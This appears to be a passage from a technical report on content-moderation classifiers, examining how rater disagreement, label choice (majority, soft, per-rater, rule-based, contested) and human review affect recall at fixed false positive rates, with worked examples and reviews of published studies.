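*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of all three methods on hateful text. It fine-tuned BERT with each method on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The individual-rater version had 106 outputs, one for each rater who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The table shows how often each classifier matched the majority label.

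| Test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the methods recovers what majority voting discards, and that separate outputs make the problem worse. This matters less for a classifier that only has to separate harmful posts from harmless ones. On 405 of the 950 posts that divided the raters, every rater chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they agreed if both labels count as harmful.

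The small gain on posts where raters agreed may matter more, since a strict threshold selects mostly those posts. But the gain is only about 24 posts, and the paper gives no significance test for it. The study reports accuracy and confidence, not recall at a fixed FPR. Its test set has 782 normal posts, so an FPR of 1% would allow seven false alarms and an FPR of 0.1% would allow none.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compare the same methods on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect decided whether each comment in that dialect was sexist. Two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, had average macro-F1 scores between 0.751 and 0.755 with all three methods. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.) None of the 16 comparisons with majority-label training showed a clear difference.

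The same three people rated every comment in a dialect, so separate outputs had less to correct here than they might elsewhere. The strictest Moroccan rater called 55% of comments sexist and the most lenient 33%, but both rated the same comments. All decisions used a threshold of 0.5, and the study's only AUC measures how well models identify comments that divide raters.

Bazaid and Zubiaga partly scored the per-rater classifiers on the share of outputs that were "sexist". With three raters, that share can take only four values, so a harm classifier that used it would produce as many ties as one whose confidence scores are round numbers. Averaging the predicted probabilities, as Muhumuza and colleagues did, avoids most of these ties.

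At Twitter, the best classifier with one output per rater had a slightly higher AUC than the baseline (0.9845 versus 0.9829) but a slightly lower area under the precision–recall curve (0.6818 versus 0.6854). The difference in area under the precision–recall curve was not significant over three training runs. Classifiers with one output per rater were also more prone to overfitting. The researchers advise leaving out the raters with the fewest labels, since there is little data for learning their habits.

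Earlier work suggested that modelling individual raters could help. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) modelled each doctor who had graded a set of retinal photographs, learned how much weight to give each doctor, and diagnosed diabetic eye disease more accurately. Some doctors are more reliable than others at that task. In judging toxicity, giving some raters more weight may change whose opinion the classifier predicts rather than make it more accurate.

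Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to predict how offensive a particular person would find a comment. They used the 107,620 comments described earlier. Each rater had seen only 20 of them, far too few for the model to learn a separate output for each rater, so the model instead took a written description of the rater as input, including demographic details and answers to a survey about online experiences. On a five-point scale, the average error for individual ratings fell 22%, from 0.88 to 0.69, and the error in predicting how much raters would vary fell 33%. Adding only an identifier for each rater increased the error for individual ratings to 0.92.

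A content filter can't use this improvement directly, because it has no information about which raters the evaluator will ask. A classifier that is given the rater's background has a different and usually higher recall limit than one that is given only the text. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a related advantage in predicting the average rating, because it is told who rated the comment and the baseline isn't. Their model could be more useful for predicting the views of the group that a comment targets, if the operator has chosen those views as the reference label. They measured average error throughout, not recall at a fixed FPR.

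### A closer match to the votes is not higher recall

Most of these studies find that soft labels bring a classifier's probabilities closer to the observed vote shares. This helps an operator estimate how many readers would object, but it may not change which texts the classifier flags at a given FPR.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects more clearly than the other studies. It used 9,553 Instagram comments that most raters had judged to be cyberbullying, each graded as mild, moderate or severe by five raters. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294, measured here as the squared distance from the observed vote shares. Simple calibration reduced the score to 0.182, and a slightly more elaborate adjustment, fitted to the vote shares without retraining the model, reduced it to 0.144. Training on vote shares and then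 applying the same adjustment gave 0.137.

The simple calibration was temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number. In a yes/no task, this can't change the order of the texts, so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged. Bisharat and colleagues repeated their analysis on one such task, irony detection. Temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap between the original Brier score and the best possible one, and training on vote shares raised the figure only to 67%. Nearly all of the improvement in Brier score was therefore possible without changing recall at any FPR.

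A classifier can match the vote shares more closely than another and still have lower recall. In the four-group example, suppose one classifier matches the vote shares except that it can't distinguish the 0.95 group from the 0.6 group and scores both at 0.72. Another matches them except that it scores the 0.2 group at 0.05. The first has about half the total squared error of the second. But at an FPR of 0.1%, its recall is 13%, while the second reaches the full 30% because it still ranks the groups in the right order.

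Higher recall at the default threshold isn't enough evidence either. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments that leave something unstated, soft labels raised recall from 60.8% to 70.6% on the class that annotators disagreed about most. Majority voting had turned many of these disputed cases into "none", so a model trained on majority labels would tend to predict the class less often. Lowering that model's threshold might have raised recall as much. LeanGuard's noise test has the same weakness because it uses F1 at the default threshold.

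### What a loss on unanimous texts would do

In the Arabic study, the soft-label classifiers matched the raters more closely on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but less closely on unanimous comments in six of the eight. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that soft labels would produce this pattern if they simply moved predictions towards the middle of the scale. A strict threshold depends mainly on texts that nearly everyone agrees about, so soft labels may reduce recall at low false positive rates.

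But part of the loss comes from having only three raters. If 80% of people would call a comment sexist, three raters will all do so 51% of the time. When they do, a model that correctly predicts 0.8 is 0.2 away from the observed share of 1, while an overconfident model that predicts 0.95 is only 0.05 away. If the raters split 2–1, the correct model is closer. Even a perfect model would therefore appear less accurate than an overconfident one on unanimous comments and more accurate on contested ones.

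Bisharat and colleagues found large errors on unanimous comments too, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split 3–2. They say this is because soft-label models rarely predict near-certainty. But the model trained on vote shares did better on unanimous comments than the majority-trained model, so soft labels don't always make predictions worse there. Soft labels gave no benefit on the 487 severe comments, where the majority-trained model had the lower Brier score in six of ten test folds after both were calibrated.

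If soft labels lower every confident score in the same way, recall at a fixed FPR doesn't change. It falls only if the ranking of the texts changes. In the four-group example at an FPR of 0.1%, suppose 100 of the 500 most harmful texts drop to the bottom of the ranking. The classifier loses 95 harmful votes but regains about 8 by flagging more of the next group, so its recall falls from 30% to 25%.

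Mistakes on harmless texts would lower recall far more. If 95 of the 95,000 ordinary texts moved to the top of the ranking, they would use up nearly all of the 98 false alarms the target allows, and recall would fall to about 3%. Those 95 texts are less than 0.1% of the total, so moving them would barely change accuracy or the average distance from the vote shares. The Arabic test set is too small to detect such a shift, because it has only about 780 comments that the majority called not sexist, and an FPR of 0.1% would allow no false alarms among them.

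### The reference label can decide which method wins

Changing the reference label can also change which of two classifiers has the higher recall. The next table gives recall at an FPR of 0.1% in the four-group example for the classifier described above, which confuses the top two groups, and for another that confuses the second and third.

| Classifier | Against one random rater | Against the majority of a very large panel |
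|---|---|---|
| Can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.6 | 13% | 100% |
| Can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.2 | 26% | 35% |

The first classifier resembles one trained on majority labels from a very large panel, since its top two groups, with vote shares of 0.95 and 0.6, get the same majority label. It is perfect when tested against those labels. When it is tested against a single rater, most of its false positives are texts that 40% of people consider harmless. A developer who expects complaints from individual readers should therefore be wary of a training method that did best when tested against majority labels.

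In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) found that training BERT on hard labels gave the best macro-F1 but the worst cross-entropy against the vote shares. Up to three people marked the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and a hard label was positive if anyone chose the emotion, even if most did not. Macro-F1 was 0.616 with hard labels, 0.589 with ordinary soft labels, and 0.607 with soft labels weighted by the intensity of the emotion. Cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 0.681 with hard labels, 0.577 with ordinary soft labels, and 0.548 with weighted soft labels.

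The F1 comparison may be slightly unfair to soft labels. If one rater in three chooses an emotion, the hard label is positive but the soft label is only 0.33, so a soft-label model needs a low threshold to match. Ohman and Koufakou tried thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90, and both soft-label models did best at 0.10, the lowest they tried. An even lower threshold might have narrowed the gap. If each of three interchangeable raters chooses an emotion with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)³. This rises with p, so in theory the two kinds of label again lead to the same ranking. The results come from a single training run and don't include recall at a fixed FPR.

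The same thing happens in competitions. Bazaid and Zubiaga recount the results of EXIST 2023, in which teams tried to detect sexism in tweets each rated by six people. The team that ranked first on majority labels ranked between 14th and 16th when the organizers scored systems against the distribution of votes.

The choice of reference label can also make an improvement look smaller without changing which model scores higher. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) describes improvements to a model for detecting diabetic eye disease, made partly by giving it sharper images. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution brought a gain of only about 1% against the specialists' majority vote. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus the specialists reached after discussing their disagreements. If soft labels do improve low-FPR recall,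 a test against noisy majority labels could understate the improvement in the same way.

Evaluators could use existing data to test whether training on vote shares improves recall at a low FPR. The public Wikipedia collection from Wulczyn and colleagues includes 37,611 randomly sampled comments with about ten votes each, and a majority of raters labeled roughly 340 of them as attacks. Evaluators could train one classifier on majority labels and another on vote shares, using the collection's other 78,126 comments, and compare their recall on the random sample. An FPR of 0.1% would allow only about 37 false alarms, so only a fairly large difference in recall would be clear. Scoring both classifiers against the majority label and against single votes would show whether the choice of reference label changes which one performs better.

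## Raising the limit by changing the labels

No training method can lift a classifier above the recall limit, but an evaluator can change the limit by choosing a different reference label, such as the majority vote of a larger panel. An evaluator or operator can also write stricter rules, add a third label for contested texts, set thresholds for individual readers, or send contested texts to human reviewers. Each option changes what the classifier has to predict, so higher recall afterwards doesn't mean it catches more of what people find harmful.

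### Asking for an opinion or applying a policy

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own opinions. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a single standard set out in written guidelines, so any disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that they are inadequate. The paper recommends choosing one of the two, because most datasets were not labelled properly in either way.

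They tested the difference on 200 tweets, each of which had split an earlier panel of three raters 2–1. Three groups of 20 people labelled the same tweets under different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than asking for opinions. Ross and colleagues had also found that showing people a definition did little to improve agreement. They suspected that raters needed more detailed instructions, and this experiment supports that explanation.

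If "hateful" was the less common answer, the published figures work out to a recall of 36% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 16% when one person in the opinion group is scored against another. In the group with detailed guidelines, recall would be 82% and the FPR about 4%. That FPR is still too high for a 1% target, but these tweets were unusually contested.

The four-group example shows how much a rule could raise the recall limit. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 texts with a vote share of 0.6 and 700 of the 3,500 with a share of 0.2 break the rule, and 95% of trained reviewers label each text in these two groups correctly. The limit then rises from 30% to 83% at an FPR of 0.1%, and from 62% to 85% at an FPR of 1%. Small lapses in applying the rule lower the limit considerably. If only 90% of reviewers label each of these texts correctly, the limit at an FPR of 0.1% is 52%.

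For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues labelled 4,000 posts under the policy of the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers judged every post and a third settled disputes. Kappa was 0.81, although about 30% of the posts were unsafe, far more than in ordinary traffic. Given the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a recall of 67% on 1,000 random posts, and its precision implies an FPR of between 1% and 2%. Fewer than 30 of those posts were unsafe, so the recall estimate is rough.

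Detailed rules take work to write and apply. Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and more than 26,000 in Meta's. Röttger and colleagues point out that people who write guidelines need to know the subject, and that raters need training and enough time per text. They also note that every set of guidelines has gaps where raters fall back on their own judgment.

Labelling policies also change. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a collection of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, labelled by 20 expert moderators, and reports that revisions to the policy changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A classifier's recall before such a revision can't be compared with its recall afterwards.

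A shared rule makes raters consistent with one another, but not with people who apply a different rule. *Explain the Flag* (2026) had raters relabel existing hate speech datasets under a new definition. Agreement among these raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. Their labels often differed from the original ones, most of all in French, where their agreement with each other was highest.

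The wording of the question also affects the labels. A developer might ask raters only whether a comment has certain features, then apply the rule automatically. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this labels more items as violations than asking people directly whether the rule was broken, and that models trained on such labels flag too much. The gap between the two methods was 15 to 20 percentage points for photographs of meals and dogs but less than 8 for comments. The labels differed significantly for only 3.5% of individual comments, which is no more than chance could produce.

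### Correcting errors

Better rules still leave some annotation errors, which a second review can remove. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) examined how much of the disagreement in their data was real. Three annotators answered questions about what Reddit comments implied, such as whom a comment targeted and whether it accused the target of bad behaviour. Depending on the question, their answers were identical on 34% to 82% of the comments. After the researchers corrected errors and counted compatible answers as matching, agreement was at least 72% for every question.

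Accepting compatible answers often improved agreement more than correcting errors did. For example, one comment linked an earthquake in Turkey to President Erdoğan's religious policies. One annotator recorded that it described harm to Muslim Turks, another recorded that it accused the president of bad behaviour, and both were right. Correcting errors alone raised agreement by 2 to 21 percentage points, and by only 4 points on the question with the least initial agreement.

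These results are weak evidence about whether correction would settle disputes over harm itself. The analysis covers 47 of 499 English comments, and the annotators had already agreed on the first four questions about each of the 47, including whether it was potentially toxic. Kappa for that question averaged only 0.42 across the dataset's six languages. The annotators could also see each other's answers while correcting their own, which makes it easier to agree.

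### A third label for contested texts

Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers, labels content "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Qwen (2025) defines content as controversial if its harmfulness may depend on context or if different applications may have different policies on it.

The new label came from models' predictions rather than raters' votes. The developers split their training data in half, trained a strict and a permissive model on each half by varying the proportion of safe examples, and used both models to label the other half. Texts that the two models labelled differently became "controversial". Such texts lie close to a model's decision boundary, but they may not be the ones that people disagree about. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compared a commercial model's uncertainty with disagreement among the raters of Civil Comments and found almost no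 correlation (−0.04). Perspective's scores matched rater disagreement better in a smaller comparison, so the relationship varies by model.

Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that counts controversial texts as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe. The largest model's F1 on ToxicChat is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on Aegis it is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The published average for English prompts, 90.0, uses whichever mode scored higher on each test set. Using a single mode throughout would give 86.2 for strict or 86.3 for loose, both below the 87.0 of a competing classifier, PolyGuard.

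The two modes work like two thresholds. The test sets still have yes/no labels, so a third answer from the classifier does not change the recall limit. The limit changes only if the evaluator adds a third category to the reference labels.

For example, the classifier in the first section flagged 600 of 1,000 harmful texts and 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose reviewers now mark 500 of these 11,000 texts as contested. Of these, 300 were labelled harmful, and the classifier flagged 100 of them. The other 200 were labelled harmless, and it flagged 60.

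| Treatment of contested texts | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 60% (600 of 1,000) | 1.0% (100 of 10,000) |
| Left out | 71% (500 of 700) | 0.4% (40 of 9,800) |
| Counted as harmful | 55% (660 of 1,200) | 0.4% (40 of 9,800) |
| Counted as harmless | 71% (500 of 700) | 1.9% (200 of 10,300) |

A developer who left out the contested texts could report that recall had risen by 11 points and false alarms had fallen by more than half, even though the classifier's output had not changed.

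The recall limit changes just as much. In the four-group example, leaving out the texts with vote shares of 0.6 and 0.2 raises the limit at an FPR of 0.1% from 30% to 71%, but it also removes two-thirds of the harmful votes from the test. A classifier could flag all 4,500 of those texts, or none, without affecting its score, but an operator would still have to decide what to do with them. Some datasets drop such texts before anyone sees the results. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), for example, expert adjudicators can remove cases that have no stable interpretation under the policy.

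Medical researchers have the same problem with tests that return an unclear result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against excluding patients with unclear results and recommends reporting positive, unclear and negative results separately. In a review of a blood test for bacterial infection, counting unclear results as positive raised sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from 91% to 92%, but it also raised the FPR from 8% to 18%, according to *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*. Evaluators of harm classifiers could similarly report the share of contested texts that a classifier flags, alongside its recall and FPR on the rest.

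Giving raters a third option doesn't remove all disagreement either. Raters for *Explain the Flag* could answer "unsure", yet on 29% of the English texts at least one rater said "yes" and another said "no".

### Thresholds for individuals and groups

If people disagree because some are more easily offended than others, a platform could let each reader choose a threshold. The reference label is then that reader's own opinion, and the chosen threshold gives the system information about that opinion beyond what the text contains.

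Using each reader's own judgment as the label can raise the recall limit. In the four-group example, suppose half of readers are strict and half are lenient, and the texts with a vote share of 0.6 offend 90% of strict readers but only 30% of lenient ones. If the system has information about which kind of reader it is serving, the recall limit at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 30% to 48%. At an FPR of 1% the limit stays at 62%, because the system can flag all of these texts for everyone without exceeding that rate.

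*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* gives the best-known estimate of the benefit. Its participants agreed with Perspective on only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above. The best single Perspective threshold predicted which comments people did not want to see with 37% accuracy. Using a separate threshold for each person raised the accuracy to 68%, which the paper describes as an 86% improvement.

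That improvement is mostly due to a weak baseline. The researchers chose the single threshold to maximize F1. The published precision and accuracy imply that it flagged nearly every comment, although participants objected to only about a third. A filter that flagged nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. The researchers also appear to have chosen and tested each personal threshold on the same 20 ratings, which would inflate its accuracy.

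Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. The paper's introduction puts the gain at 22%, but its results range from a slight loss for thresholds based on race to a gain of 20.6% for those based on age. This is unsurprising because most disagreement occurs within groups rather than between them.

A personal threshold also leaves the classifier's ranking of the texts unchanged. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. Readers who don't mind swearing but want to avoid threats can't separate the two by moving a threshold, because any setting that lets this comment through also lets through every threat with a lower score.

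To show with 95% confidence that a personal threshold meets a strict target, such as an FPR of at most 1%, a reader would have to label at least 299 harmless comments, far more than most readers would. Personal thresholds are also suitable only for decisions about what one reader sees. A platform that removes a post removes it for everybody, and a company can't let users choose how readily its chatbot helps with weapons.

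### Sending contested texts to reviewers

An operator can also let the classifier decide the clear cases and send the rest to a person whose ruling is final. If that ruling becomes the reference label, the decision on every reviewed text is correct by definition. If the reference label is still a random reader's vote, review doesn't help, because the answer most readers would give predicts that vote at least as well as one reviewer can.

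The next table shows how much 500 reviews would raise the highest possible recall in the four-group example, depending on which texts the operator sends. The figures apply if the rulings count as correct and reviewers uphold the same share of texts as readers would.

| Texts reviewed | Gain at 0.1% FPR | Gain at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with a vote share of 0.95 | 2 points | 0.3 points |
| 500 with a vote share of 0.6 | 15 points | 2.5 points |
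| 500 with a vote share of 0.2 | 5 points | 5 points |

The most useful texts to review are those ranked near the point where the false positive rate reaches its limit. If the limit is 0.1%, these are the texts that divide people most evenly, and if it is 1%, they are texts that four in five people consider harmless.

Most research on review measures something else. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, simulated a moderator who could check between 0.1% and 20% of comments. Sending the moderator the comments with scores closest to 0.5 consistently gave a higher AUC than sending those with the highest scores. But the simulated moderator always agreed with the dataset's label. A real moderator would disagree with the label most often on contested comments, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit.

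Yadav instead weighted a missed toxic comment five times as heavily as a wrong removal, which makes the best threshold a probability of about 17%. Reviewing the comments with calibrated probabilities closest to that threshold did much better than choosing comments at random, while reviewing those closest to 50% did slightly worse. Someone who cares more about false alarms would have a higher threshold, but reviewing the comments closest to it would still be the better approach.

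Review takes a lot of work. In the four-group example, reviewing all 4,500 contested texts would raise the limit at an FPR of 0.1% to 90%. On a service with a million messages a day and the same mix of texts, that would mean 45,000 reviews a day, or 750 hours of work at one minute each. Harmful posts may also stay up while they wait for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) argues that fixed thresholds for review are inefficient because they ignore changes in the number of posts and available reviewers. *QUEST* (2021) uses simulations to set such thresholds, taking into account how many people have already viewed a post. Chatbot users can't wait in a queue for review, which is one reason companies use a second model for this job.

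### Agreement by rule and the dissent it hides

A written rule can make reviewers agree on labels without changing anyone's opinion of what is harmful. In the example above, where a rule raised the limit at an FPR of 0.1% from 30% to 83%, the best classifier flags the 1,800 texts that most reviewers consider violations. Readers' opinions of those texts haven't changed, so a random reader would still disagree with 46% of the flags. Scored against readers' votes, the classifier has a recall of 50% and an FPR of 0.8%. A classifier that ranked texts by readers' vote share instead of by the rule could reach a recall of 60% at the same FPR. The rule therefore raises measured recall but makes the classifier worse at predicting what readers find harmful.

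The dissent may also come mainly from people with little say over the rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one standard can mean disregarding minority views if marginalized people don't help write it.

However, a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, so it has to apply some rule. Without a written rule, the outcome depends on which raters labeled the training data. Taking a majority vote also hides dissent. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines at least make the chosen standard visible, so people can challenge it. This is a good reason to enforce a policy consistently, but not to assume the public agrees whenever trained reviewers do.

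An operator can score the classifier against rulings under the policy to measure how well it enforces the rules, and collect readers' opinions on a random sample of the same texts to measure how many people object to the rules themselves. Widespread dissent would be a strong reason to reconsider a rule about rudeness, where the harm depends largely on how readers react. It would matter less for a rule about instructions for building a weapon, because the weapon can kill people who never read them.
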